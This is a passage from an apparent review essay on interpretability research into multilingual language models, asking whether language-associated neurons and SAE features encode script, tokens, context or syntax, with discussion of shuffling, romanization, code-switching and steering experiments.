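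A continuous measure, such as the change in each originally selected feature's activation rate, would make the results even more informative. The Spanish feature described earlier would then show a change of one percentage point in Portuguese and none in Spanish, instead of disappearing from the Spanish set. Verma and colleagues compared activation rates, but mainly as averages and distributions over whole sets, where increases in some features can cancel out decreases in others. Tracking each feature separately would avoid this, and the change between samples A and B would show how much variation is normal.

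### How well was the sparsity explanation tested?

Verma and colleagues' explanation for the unstable results in Gemma's SAEs is plausible, since small feature sets do produce erratic scores. If they are right, the overlap should be high when there are enough features, and they checked this and report that it was. However, they don't say how many features they considered enough. They also added features shared by four or five languages, which may survive shuffling more easily because they are more general, so the higher overlap could come from the kind of feature as well as the number.

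Researchers could test this directly by drawing small random sets of features from the languages with the most features and checking whether the scores vary as much as they do in languages with few features. This would change the number of features but not their kind. If the languages with few features scored consistently lower than the random sets, small numbers wouldn't be a sufficient explanation, because in the simple model a small set makes the similarity more variable but not lower on average.

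The losses in Latin-script languages in Llama need the same test. The five languages with the fewest features in that model (English, German, French, Spanish and Italian) all use the Latin alphabet. If each feature in a set of 13 has a 90% chance of remaining, the set's similarity will be 0.63 or lower about one time in seven. A small feature count could therefore explain a low score in one of these languages, but it would be less likely to explain a consistent drop across several.

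Relaxing the requirement that a feature be active in 98% of examples would also enlarge the sets, without requiring the added features to be shared by more languages. It would admit features active only in certain constructions, such as Hindi sentences with *ne*. If those features disappeared under shuffling while the original ones remained, the 98% rule would partly explain the high overlap.

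## What happens when the script changes and the language stays the same?

Romanization, unlike shuffling, keeps every word in its place and so leaves the grammar of the sentence intact, but it replaces the letters. A unit that tracked Hindi grammar, or Hindi in general, should survive romanization as long as the model can still make sense of the text. Most of the units that Verma and colleagues selected did not survive, and this is their main evidence that the units encode surface form.

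### The romanization experiment

Verma and colleagues used FLORES+ sentences in eleven languages: Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, English and Spanish. They converted the text to Latin letters with the ICU transliterator, a standard program that maps one script to another by rule. They made one version with diacritics, the marks that distinguish *ī* from *i*, and one without, so that *paṛhī* becomes *parhi*. They ran LAPE and SAE-LAPE on the original text and on each romanized version, and compared the results.

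Hindi in native script and in two romanized versions had three largely separate sets of units, both for neurons and for SAE features. Even the two romanized versions shared few units, although they differ only in their diacritics. Overall, the overlap between native and romanized text was about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. If the sets are equal in size, about 20% of the original units remain in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one, compared with about 75% after shuffling.

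The units activated by romanized text had almost no overlap with those activated by English, whichever language was romanized, so sharing an alphabet with English is not enough to activate the English units. Verma and colleagues conclude that romanized text occupies a separate region from both the native script and English.

Some difference is inevitable in the first layers, because the two versions consist of different tokens. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the neuron overlap reached about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16 and never rose much higher, and the overlap for SAE features stayed low throughout. Verma and colleagues therefore argue that the separation is more than a side effect of tokenization. It could still depend on tokens, because each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so a unit in layer 9 can still respond to the input token.

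Romanization also changed the activation rates and entropies of the selected units much more than shuffling did. These changes appeared even among units that were selected on both native and romanized text, so the low overlap is unlikely to come only from units near a threshold.

### Serbian in two scripts

Karne changed the script of Serbian, which is written in both Cyrillic and Latin. His data were 300 FLORES+ sentences in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, with a paraphrase of every sentence. Native speakers checked the paraphrases.

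For each version, Karne recorded which SAE features were active on the last token, then computed the Jaccard similarity between the two sets. Averaged over all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, the results were:

| Comparison | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 |
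| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

Changing the script therefore made less difference than rewording the sentence. The last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, which is the same in both scripts, but this can't explain much of the overlap, because unrelated English and Russian sentences usually end in a full stop too and their overlap was only 0.13.

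Serbian takes more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin script, about 2.3 per word compared with 2.0. Sentences with a larger difference in token count had slightly lower overlap, but this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences.

*One Language, Two Scripts*, an earlier experiment with 30 sets of sentences, reported a similar result for five sizes of Gemma 3. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model (270 million parameters) to 0.65 in the largest (27 billion). Over the same range, the overlap between unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. Larger models thus seem to represent the two scripts more similarly, and not because their features have become less specific.

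The 0.73 overlap may be unusually high. When Karne repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B with a different collection of SAEs, the overlap between scripts was 0.48. Script still made the least difference, but Llama 3.1 8B is much closer than Gemma 3 27B to the models Verma and colleagues tested.

### How both results can be right

The overlaps of 0.73 and 0.11 are compatible because the two experiments compared different sets of features. Verma and colleagues compared units chosen because they favour particular languages. Karne compared every feature active on one token, including features for the topic, the end of a sentence or a piece of news, which can be active in any language. LAPE and SAE-LAPE leave out such general features because they aren't selective for particular languages.

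In one middle layer of Gemma 3 27B, about 22 features were active on each text. If three of them were specific to Serbian in one script, and three others replaced them when the script changed, the two sets would still share 19 of 25 distinct features, an overlap of 0.76. The overlap could therefore be as high as the one Karne found even if every language-associated feature changed with the script.

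Token position also matters. By the last token, the model has processed the whole sentence, and features there can summarize its content. A feature that is active on Cyrillic letters in the middle of words may be inactive on a final full stop, so it would be left out of the comparison. SAE-LAPE counts activity on all tokens, so such a feature would be prominent.

Familiarity could matter too, since models see both Serbian scripts far more often than machine-romanized text. Karne found signs of this within Serbian. Features for topics and meanings that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase often failed to activate on the Serbian version, especially in Cyrillic. In layer 53 of 62, they were inactive on 25.6% of the Serbian Latin versions and 34.6% of the Cyrillic ones. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier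 in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

Karne thinks training data could explain this gap, because Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages and roughly 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin letters. In layer 16, the scripts were almost the same (20.8% and 21.3%). If a moderately rarer script can reduce the activity of features for meaning, machine-romanized Hindi or Korean could reduce it much more.

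### Romanizing every language at once

The selection procedure could also lower the overlap, even for a unit that responds to its language in any script. Verma and colleagues romanized all the non-Latin languages before selecting units again, so the comparison used to select each language's units also changed. This explanation is inferred from the LAPE formula, and they did not test it.

A hypothetical neuron is active on 40% of Hindi tokens in either script. On native text, it is active on 2% of tokens in each of the other ten languages, and its entropy is about 1.40. After romanization, Urdu and Bengali no longer have distinctive scripts, and the neuron becomes active on 30% of their tokens. Its entropy rises to about 1.63, so it could drop out of the lowest 1% even though its response to Hindi has not changed.

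Spanish can be used to measure this effect because it is already written in Latin letters. Romanization with diacritics leaves Spanish text unchanged, so any change in the Spanish units must come from the other languages. Verma and colleagues report a higher overlap for Spanish than for the other languages, which fits their explanation. But the Spanish score is still below 1 because the comparison changed, and this probably lowers the other languages' scores by a similar amount.

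Romanizing one language at a time would remove most of this problem. The selection for Hindi could use romanized Hindi alongside the other languages in their own scripts, such as Russian in Cyrillic and Bengali in Bengali script. It would be simpler to compare each original unit's activation rate on Hindi in its native script and on romanized Hindi, since that doesn't depend on any other language.

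### What the transliterator produces

Romanization can also lose or distort information. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Transliteration Guidelines* explain that the same text can be converted under many systems, and that the Korean rules are meant to be reversible. Sasongko points out in a blog post about ICU that this reversibility turns the Korean word for "flower" into *kkoch*, which is not the usual romanization.

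Transliteration works worse for Japanese. ICU gives Chinese characters their Mandarin pronunciation, even in Japanese text, and Japanese uses these characters for most nouns and verb stems. In *transliterate kanji into latin with swift*, a programmer posting as NilsBerni converted the verb 見る (*miru*, "to see") and got *jiànru*. This output combines a Mandarin syllable with a Japanese verb ending, so it isn't Japanese in Latin letters in any usual sense.

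Romanizing Chinese without diacritics removes the tones, which makes many different words identical. A unit might therefore stop responding to this text because information about the words is missing, as well as because the script changed. For South Asian languages, Verma and colleagues also used Dakshina, a dataset whose romanization takes context into account, but only for supplementary analysis because its sentences don't match across languages.

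Russian and Bulgarian have the fewest of these difficulties because both alphabets are small and their letters correspond fairly well to Latin letters or short combinations of them. The results for these two languages are therefore the most useful for separating the effects of script from everything else.

### Do the models understand romanized text?

To test whether the models failed to understand romanized text, Verma and colleagues had each model translate native-script and romanized sentences into English after seeing eight examples. They scored the translations with the measure from *BERTScore* (2019), which compares vector representations of words, so a translation can score well without matching the reference word for word.

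| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Marathi | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
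| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Verma and colleagues probably reported scores rescaled against a baseline, in which case 0.14 is only a little above that baseline. In an example from the documentation of the scoring software, *bert-score 0.3.13*, rescaling turns a raw score of 0.96 into 0.76. These numbers imply a baseline of about 0.83, so a raw score of 0.14 would be implausibly low.

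Llama 3 8B translates romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic, yet Verma and colleagues report low overlap between the units for the two scripts. Failure to recognize the romanized text is therefore an unlikely explanation for the low overlap in Russian. Bulgarian is nearly as good an example. With romanized text, the model loses much of its ability to translate Hindi and nearly all of its ability to translate Japanese and Korean, so low overlap in those languages could easily mean that it didn't recognize the text.

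Verma and colleagues also cite Spanish, which scores 0.73 both before and after romanization. Romanization hardly changes Spanish text, so the matching scores don't show how well the model processes romanized text.

The main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, where the problem is worse. That model scored 0.42 on romanized Russian, 0.36 on Bulgarian and at most 0.14 on the other seven non-Latin languages. Its low overlap of 0.11 may come partly from poor comprehension. Llama 3 8B handles romanized text better and also has a higher overlap, but comparing two models isn't enough to show that one causes the other. Plotting overlap against translation score for each language would be a better test.

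The translation prompts also gave the models help they may not have had during unit selection. Their eight examples show which language the text is in and how the transliterator spells it. A model might translate a romanized sentence correctly after these examples but process the same sentence as an unknown language when it appears alone.

### Shared meaning across scripts

Other experiments suggest that models can represent a word's meaning in nearly the same way in either script. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) prompted Gemma 2 9B to translate single words into Italian. They took the model's internal activations for a Hindi word, such as the word for "elephant", and used them to replace the activations for a different word in another prompt. They did this once with the Hindi word in Devanagari and once with it in Latin letters.

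The inserted activations had nearly the same effect on the Italian output either way. The KL divergence between the results, which is zero for identical probability distributions, was below 0.01. The same was true when the researchers averaged the activations from several Indian languages. They chose simple single words and included five examples in each prompt, so the result shows what the model can do under good conditions. It doesn't show that the model handles whole sentences of ICU output the same way.

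Saji and colleagues also looked for romanized words inside the model. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which token that layer would predict. When Gemma 2 9B was producing a word in a non-Latin script, pieces of the romanized word sometimes appeared in the last ten layers, before the native script did. They found this in six of the seven languages, but not in Chinese.

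Romanized pieces appeared in only a minority of cases, at most about 1% of the time for the first token of a word in most languages and up to about 20% for the last token. This is evidence of a link between the two scripts, but it doesn't show that models generally convert everything into Latin letters first.

Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, studied where in a language model the script of its output is determined. They compared how four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, process Hindi and Arabic sentences and their romanized versions. The difference between the scripts was clearest in the later layers. Adding the average difference in activations between the two versions to a model's activations could switch the script of its answer. After this change, for example, Llama responded to a Devanagari question about time management with Hindi in Latin letters.

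They then traced the choice of script to a few attention heads, the parts that make up a layer's attention step. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the activity of five heads at every step with their activity on Devanagari text made the model answer all 70 romanized Hindi prompts in Devanagari. Replacing it only for the first token worked on 36% of prompts, and replacing the activity of five random heads never worked. Heads they found using Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most of the other languages they tested, including Russian and Greek.

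These interventions don't separate script from language perfectly. In one published example, the model received a request in Marathi for a short story. With the heads replaced, it wrote the story in Latin letters, as intended, but in Hindi instead of Marathi. The main metric covered only the script, so it would count this as a success.

The late choice of script helps explain how shared meaning can coexist with separate language-associated units. A language model predicts the next token at every position, even when it isn't generating text. Its later layers must prepare a Devanagari token for Devanagari text and a Latin token for romanized text, so many units there should differ even if the model captures the meaning of both versions equally well. The overlap Karne measured between the two Serbian scripts also dropped sharply near the output.

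Verma and colleagues studied only the feed-forward layers, so their experiments can't show what the attention heads do. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the two could be connected, with language-selective neurons computing signals that the heads then use.

### What script sensitivity implies about syntax

If the model can still work out the grammar after the script changes, a unit that stops responding does not represent a grammatical relation independently of script. Russian and Bulgarian in the larger models come closest to meeting that condition. In romanized Japanese, a unit that tracked objects or verb endings might stop responding only because the model could no longer identify them.

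But a unit can be sensitive to both script and syntax. For example, a unit might be active on Russian direct objects only when they are written in Cyrillic. Romanization would remove it from the selection, so it would look like a script unit even though it also distinguishes objects from subjects. The romanization experiment can therefore show that a unit depends on script without ruling out that it also depends on syntax.

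The romanization and shuffling experiments used different collections of text, so their overlap scores can't be combined. Researchers could learn more by repeating both on the same text and following each unit. Suppose both experiments started from the same set of units in Llama 3.2 1B, and 80% dropped out after romanization and 25% after shuffling. At least 55% of the units would then survive shuffling but not romanization, and these would be the best candidates for encoding tokens or script. Between 5% and 25% would fail both tests and might need both a particular script and normal word order.

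Serbian would allow a more direct test. In *Marko čita knjigu* ("Marko is reading a book"), the ending *-u* marks *knjigu* as the object. In Cyrillic, the same word is *књигу*. A unit that was active on object endings in both scripts, but not on the same nouns as subjects, could not be tracking particular letters or tokens. Neither Verma and colleagues nor Karne ran this test, which would require selecting language-associated units on natural Serbian text in each script while keeping the other languages unchanged.

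## Do the features respond to single tokens or to the language around them?

People can often identify a language without knowing any of its grammar. Qian and Scherrer counted letters to tell whether a model had switched between Norwegian and Swedish, since *æ* and *ø* belong to Norwegian and *ä* and *ö* to Swedish. They used this method because language-identification software can be unreliable on short texts in closely related languages.

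Many pairs of languages have no letters unique to either one, but weaker clues add up quickly. If each word in a text is three times as likely in Spanish as in French, and the words are treated as independent, four words favour Spanish by 3⁴, or 81, to 1, whatever their order. fastText works similarly, averaging vectors for the short character sequences in a text and using a simple classifier to pick the language from the average.

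The classifier that Andrylie and colleagues built from SAE features is simpler still. It counts how often each language's features are active across all tokens and layers, then chooses the language with the highest count. In Llama 3.2 1B, it came close to fastText, while a version that counted neurons did poorly. In Gemma 2, both versions were broadly comparable to fastText but weaker on certain languages. The method favours languages with more features, as Andrylie and colleagues point out, and this can cause errors when a text mixes languages.

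Counting active features ignores word order unless the individual features depend on it. In one English sentence that Andrylie and colleagues analysed, the features in the first three layers were active mainly on commas and function words such as "has", "the" and "of". Some features in the last layer were active on almost the whole sentence, which they interpret as recognition of overall English structure. But a feature that only detected that the text was English would also be active on almost every token, so a feature can be excellent evidence of a language without using any syntax.

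### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

If a token alone is enough to activate a feature, it should also do so in unrelated text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applied this test to supposed reasoning features. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated written-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text.

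In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a slight increase. Between 23% and 66% rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. (The range of 30% to 78% given earlier comes from a different measure, which uses normal text.) Gemma 2 2B, one of the models in Verma and colleagues' experiments, was less sensitive. About half of its features responded at least slightly, but only 1% or 2% responded strongly.

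The inserted tokens mostly had an effect without their usual neighbours. In the one configuration where the researchers compared insertion methods, simply putting the tokens at the front of the text had the largest effect for 69.7% of features.

Some features didn't respond to inserted tokens, so the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write counterexamples for 248 of them. None of the 248 reliably tracked reasoning. Some responded to formal phrases such as "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed. Similarly, a language-associated feature that depends on context doesn't necessarily depend on grammar.

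The researchers also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs may favour tokens. In their model, reasoning text has a stable cue, such as the word "wait", which occupies one direction in the activations. The rest of the reasoning varies from text to text and spreads over m other directions. An SAE that pays a penalty λ for each unit of activation keeps the cue if it is strong enough, but discards most of the spread-out part, because the amount in any single direction is too small to be worth the penalty. If b is the typical total strength of the spread-out part, the share of its squared strength that survives is at most

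2φ(u) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

and φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u. With b = 1, λ = 0.5 and 100 directions, u is 2.5 and the share is at most 1.4%. A cue with a strength of 1 would fall to 0.75 and so keep 56% of its squared strength. This is an idealized model, but a similar result holds for TopK SAEs. By analogy, an SAE might keep the signal for a common word like *ne* and lose much of the more varied information about the grammar around it.

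This study did not test language-associated features, but its method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could insert *ne* and other strongly activating Hindi tokens into English text and see whether the Hindi features respond. If they did, the tokens would be sufficient to activate the features without Hindi grammar. It would be better to insert the tokens one at a time, because several Hindi words in a row also make a short Hindi context.

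### Units that ignore a word's meaning

Individual neurons can also respond to a word regardless of its meaning in the sentence. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied 407 English words with at least two clearly different meanings, such as "bank". They compared neuron activations between sentences that shared a word but not its meaning, and between sentences that shared a meaning but used different words. In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar when the sentences shared the word than when they shared the meaning.

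In GPT-2, they then looked for neurons that responded consistently to one word and much less to others, which they called form detectors. Of these neurons, 67.3% were about equally active for both meanings of their word, and only 0.1% clearly distinguished the two. The influence of word form fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across GPT-2's layers, on a scale where 1 means that word form accounts for all the extra similarity between sentences with the same word and meaning. The effect remained in SAEs, where 18% to 36% of the active features, depending on the layer and model, did not separate the meanings.

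One of those SAE features responded to 232 different ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form. But a feature active this often can't be detecting any particular word, so the safer conclusion is only that it ignores differences between a word's senses. The same distinction applies to language-associated features, because a feature can ignore word order without being a token detector.

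Ait Hou and Hwa studied English and did not examine language-associated features. A multilingual version of their study could use words spelled the same in two languages. The first-layer Portuguese feature for *no* ("in the") would be a good candidate, because *no* also means "no" or "not" in Spanish. If the feature were just as active on *no* in Spanish sentences, it would probably be tracking the token. If it were active only in Portuguese, it would also depend on context, which could be either the language or the word's grammatical role.

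Names and numbers would help show whether a feature responds to single tokens or to the language around them. "Madrid" and "2024" look the same in Spanish and Portuguese, and they can have the same role in matching sentences. A Spanish feature that was active on "2024" only in the Spanish version would be responding to the surrounding language. This comparison also uses ordinary sentences, each in a single language, so it wouldn't require mixing languages artificially.

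### Foreign nouns in a Spanish sentence

The most direct evidence that the features respond to context comes from a code-switching experiment by Deng and colleagues. The experiment compared a feature's activity on a foreign noun at the end of a sentence with its activity on the noun alone. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, five for each language. The main results are for Spanish sentences in Gemma 2 2B.

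On their own, French and Korean nouns barely activated the Spanish features. After a Spanish sentence opening, the same nouns activated those features more strongly, though still less than Spanish nouns did. With the Spanish opening, the French features also became less active on the French nouns, and the Korean features less active on the Korean nouns. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean.

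The nouns were the same in both conditions, so a feature that depended only on the current token could not have changed. At least in this experiment, the features depended on earlier text.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger for French nouns because French and Spanish are both Romance languages. The shared alphabet could also explain it. A French noun might be mistaken for a Spanish word, especially since some words, such as *animal*, are identical in both languages. Korean script rules out that confusion. German or Vietnamese nouns would help test this, because both languages use the Latin alphabet but neither is closely related to Spanish.

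The comparison with isolated nouns also has a weakness. An isolated noun comes at the beginning of the text, where the model has almost no context, so adding any sentence opening might change the activations on that noun. The drop in the French features would be more informative if a French noun activated them less after a Spanish opening than after an equally long French one.

Five sentences per language is also a very small sample, and Deng and colleagues present the averages only as plots. If the standard deviation of the effect across sentences were as large as its average, a 95% confidence interval from five sentences would run from about −0.2 to 2.2 times the average, so it would include zero. With 100 sentences, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.2 times the average. The pattern was similar for sentences in other languages, which makes a fluke less likely, but the size of the effect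 remains uncertain.

### Would a shuffled sentence opening have the same effect?

The experiment shows that context matters, but a Spanish sentence opening supplies Spanish tokens, word combinations and grammar together. Grammar could plausibly affect how a model processes a switch between languages. In *Code-Switching and Syntax*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) built a system that had access only to syntactic information. Given pairs of slightly different code-switched sentences, it could tell the two sentences apart as well as bilingual people could. The grammar before a foreign noun can therefore carry information about whether a switch is likely there.

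Shuffling the opening would help separate these influences. Take the Spanish opening *La niña duerme en la* ("The girl sleeps in the") followed by the French noun *maison* ("house"). A Spanish feature might track the general language of the context, the word right before the noun, or the noun's grammatical relation to the preposition *en*. These possibilities predict different results for the feature's activation on *maison*:

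| Text before *maison* | Tracks the language of the context | Tracks words right after *la* | Tracks nouns that belong to *en* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *La niña duerme en la* | Active | Active | Active |
| *en niña La duerme la* | Active | Active | Weaker |
| *la duerme La en niña* | Active | Inactive | Weaker |
| *The girl sleeps in the* | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

An ordinary shuffle usually changes the word just before the noun, so without the second row, a feature that only needed *la* before a noun could seem to depend on the grammar of the whole sentence.

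The English opening is a better baseline than the noun alone because it puts the noun in a similar position. Suppose that a Spanish feature has an average activation of 1 on French nouns after an English opening, 9 after a normal Spanish opening, and 7 after a shuffled one. The share of the context effect that remains after shuffling is

(7 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 75%

If most Spanish features kept nearly all of the effect, they would probably be tracking the language of the context or the tokens in it. A large drop would be evidence that they depend on word order, and the version with a fixed last word would show how much of that drop came from the neighbouring word. Even if the features kept all of the effect, they could still be responding to some kinds of grammar, since the Spanish word endings would still be there.

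Nobody appears to have published this experiment. It would need only several random shuffles of each sentence that Deng and colleagues already have, though a larger set of sentences would be better. Running it on the features that Verma and colleagues selected would be especially useful. Deng and colleagues selected their features with a different method and from a different part of the model, so their result may not apply to those features.

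### Language information spreads to other tokens

A token can carry information about the language of a text even if it looks the same in every language. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained simple classifiers at every layer of six models to identify English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese from the vector for a sentence's last token. Average accuracy was between 18% and 20% before the first layer, no better than guessing, and between 93% and nearly 100% after it. *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports average jumps of 73.5 to 80.7 percentage points for the six models.

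Kim and Lee suggest that the architecture itself separates languages at this early stage. Much of the jump also has a simpler explanation. Before the first layer, the vector for the last token contains information only about that token, which is often a full stop. The first attention step adds information from the rest of the sentence. A classifier that could use all the tokens would probably identify the language well even before the first layer, as fastText does from character sequences. The jump does show how quickly language information reaches a token that initially has none.

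Kim and Lee also compared each classifier's language directions with the vectors the model uses to predict tokens. They assigned every token in the vocabulary to the language with the most similar direction, then checked what share of the tokens assigned to each language belonged to it. The share was below about 2% for Spanish, French and German. For Chinese, it averaged 3.9% in models trained mainly on English and 16.4% in models trained on more Chinese. They conclude that models separate languages by deeper structure learned in training, not by surface features of tokens.

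The low match scores are weak evidence that the directions are independent of tokens. Kim and Lee identified Spanish, French and German tokens by accented characters, so unaccented words such as *casa* and *maison* would not count as matches. Chinese characters are easy to recognize, but the score also depends on how many Chinese tokens the vocabulary contains. If 16% of a model's vocabulary were Chinese, assigning tokens at random would also give a score of about 16%. Kim and Lee do not compare their scores with such a baseline.

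### From tokens to a signal for the whole text

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail how evidence from individual tokens could become a signal for a whole text. A cross-layer transcoder resembles an SAE, but its features at one layer help reconstruct the outputs of the feed-forward steps at that layer and later ones. This makes it easier to trace how an early feature influences a later one. The researchers trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text, and also examined Llama 3.2 1B.

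In the 12-layer models, the early and late layers had more language-specific features, while features in the middle layers tended to be active in several languages. In the model trained on equal amounts of each language, a few features were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. These features were inactive mostly at the beginning of a text, where its language was still ambiguous, especially between English, French and German.

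A feature that tracked the language of the context would behave this way. In the Spanish and French example, the first word favours Spanish by 3 to 1, and the fourth brings the odds to 81 to 1. A feature that became active once the odds passed 20 to 1 would be inactive on the first two words and active from the third onwards. It would then stay active on punctuation, names and even an occasional French word. Shuffling the words would change little, because the clues come from the words themselves.

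Harrasse and colleagues also traced where the late language features get their information. A weighted sum of early features and token vectors could largely account for the late features, which fits the idea that the model adds up clues from tokens. However, their tracing method holds the attention pattern fixed at its values for a given text. Grammar could still influence which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the sum would not show this.

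So a feature can depend on context and still encode token statistics rather than syntax. Earlier tokens may provide enough evidence of the language to activate the feature on a token that gives no clue itself. This account fits Deng and colleagues' results without assuming that the features use Spanish grammar.

### The language the model is about to write

A language-associated feature might also track the language that the model expects to write next, which usually matches the language of the text so far. The two can differ when a model unexpectedly switches language. *SASFT* (2025) examined responses in which models suddenly switched to Chinese. On average, the value of the Chinese feature was already rising on the tokens before the first Chinese one, so the current token can't explain the rise. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports the same pattern.

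Both studies measured the feature's value before the SAE sets low values to zero. That value could therefore rise while the feature's output stayed at zero, and methods that count active features, such as SAE-LAPE, would miss the change.

Many late units also seem to help produce the output language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identified neurons that move the model's internal representations from a shared space towards the space of a particular language. The distribution of these neurons closely resembled that of language-specific neurons. Andrylie and colleagues found that their SAE features in early layers tended to promote generic output tokens, often in English or a mix of languages, while those in later layers increasingly promoted tokens in the feature's own language.

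Qian and Scherrer traced this process through Gemma 3 4B. They chose sentences that the model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but poorly in another. They took the model's internal vector for the last token of the prompt that led to the good translation and copied it into the prompt that led to the poor one, one layer at a time. That token was always a colon, so the token alone could not indicate the language. As a control, they also copied vectors from prompts with a different sentence.

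The signal for English appeared at layers 15 and 16 of 34, where copying a vector from a prompt that asked for English sharply raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation. By layer 16, similarity had risen by 28.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, whether or not the vector came from the same sentence. The signal therefore didn't depend on the words or grammar of any particular sentence.

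Content became available one layer later. On a four-choice reading test, copying the vector from a prompt with the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying a vector from a different question left accuracy near chance. When the target language was not English, the switch mostly came later, around layers 22 to 24. The stages occurred in the same order in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though at different depths.

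SAE features captured the late stage better than the early one. At layers 24 and 25 of Gemma, 50 features accounted for 91% to 95% of the average difference between pairs of related target languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish. Some late language-associated features may therefore represent the language the model is about to output rather than anything about the current token.

This could explain why the effect of a Spanish sentence opening grew with depth in Deng and colleagues' experiment. After a Spanish sentence with one French noun, the model probably still predicts a Spanish continuation. The explanation also fits Verma and colleagues' results. Romanization changes the script that the late layers prepare, but a model given shuffled Spanish probably still predicts Spanish words. A unit that prepares the output could therefore survive shuffling and disappear after romanization.

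Translation prompts could distinguish features that track the language a model has just read from features that track the language it is about to write. If a prompt gives a Spanish sentence, asks for a French translation and ends with a colon, the first kind should still indicate Spanish at the colon, while the second should indicate French. Shuffling the words of the Spanish sentence would then show whether either signal depends on their order.

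## Where is grammatical structure represented?

LAPE and SAE-LAPE select units that are active mainly in one language or a few, but languages share much of their grammar. For example, English, French, Hindi and Turkish all distinguish singular from plural, and a single feature for plurals in all four wouldn't count as language-associated. Even if no language-associated unit encoded syntax, the model could still represent it in the units that these methods leave out.

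### Grammatical features shared across languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features of this kind in Llama 3 8B, which was trained mainly on English text, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They trained an SAE on each model's residual stream at layer 16, the middle layer, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text.

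They took sentences in Aya's 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts with grammatical labels on every word. For each language and grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a simple classifier to predict the property from the model's activations. They then estimated how much each SAE feature influenced the classifier and kept the 32 most influential.

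For the same property, the feature sets from different languages had a Jaccard similarity of up to 50%, which means that two languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The two models had similar overlap, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training data to develop shared grammar. However, an SAE trained mainly on English has little opportunity to learn separate features for Polish or Hebrew grammar, which may have increased the overlap.

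To test how much the classifiers relied on shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature influential in at least two languages. Average accuracy for Llama 3 8B fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced accuracy to 64%. They also removed the features influential in only one language, and concluded from the comparison that the classifiers depend mainly on shared features.

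Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on these same classifiers. It is more informative that a small group of widely shared features accounted for most of the drop. But this shows only what the classifiers use, and the model may use something else.

Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They picked one feature each for number, gender and tense and set it to a multiple of its highest normal value. They then ran the finished translation through the model with no features changed and checked whether the classifier's answer had flipped.

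Changing one feature was often enough to turn a singular into a plural or the present tense into the past, and it rarely affected other properties. For some properties, though, changing one feature was often not enough. The values also needed tuning for each property and language, and some changes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a classifier had much less effect on what the model wrote.

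### Word endings or relations between words?

Most of the properties that Brinkmann and colleagues studied are visible in individual words. "Scientists" is plural wherever it appears, and the German *war* ("was") is in the past tense. The classifiers also used activations summed over all the tokens in a sentence, so they could succeed by detecting a plural word anywhere in it, without connecting that word to a verb.

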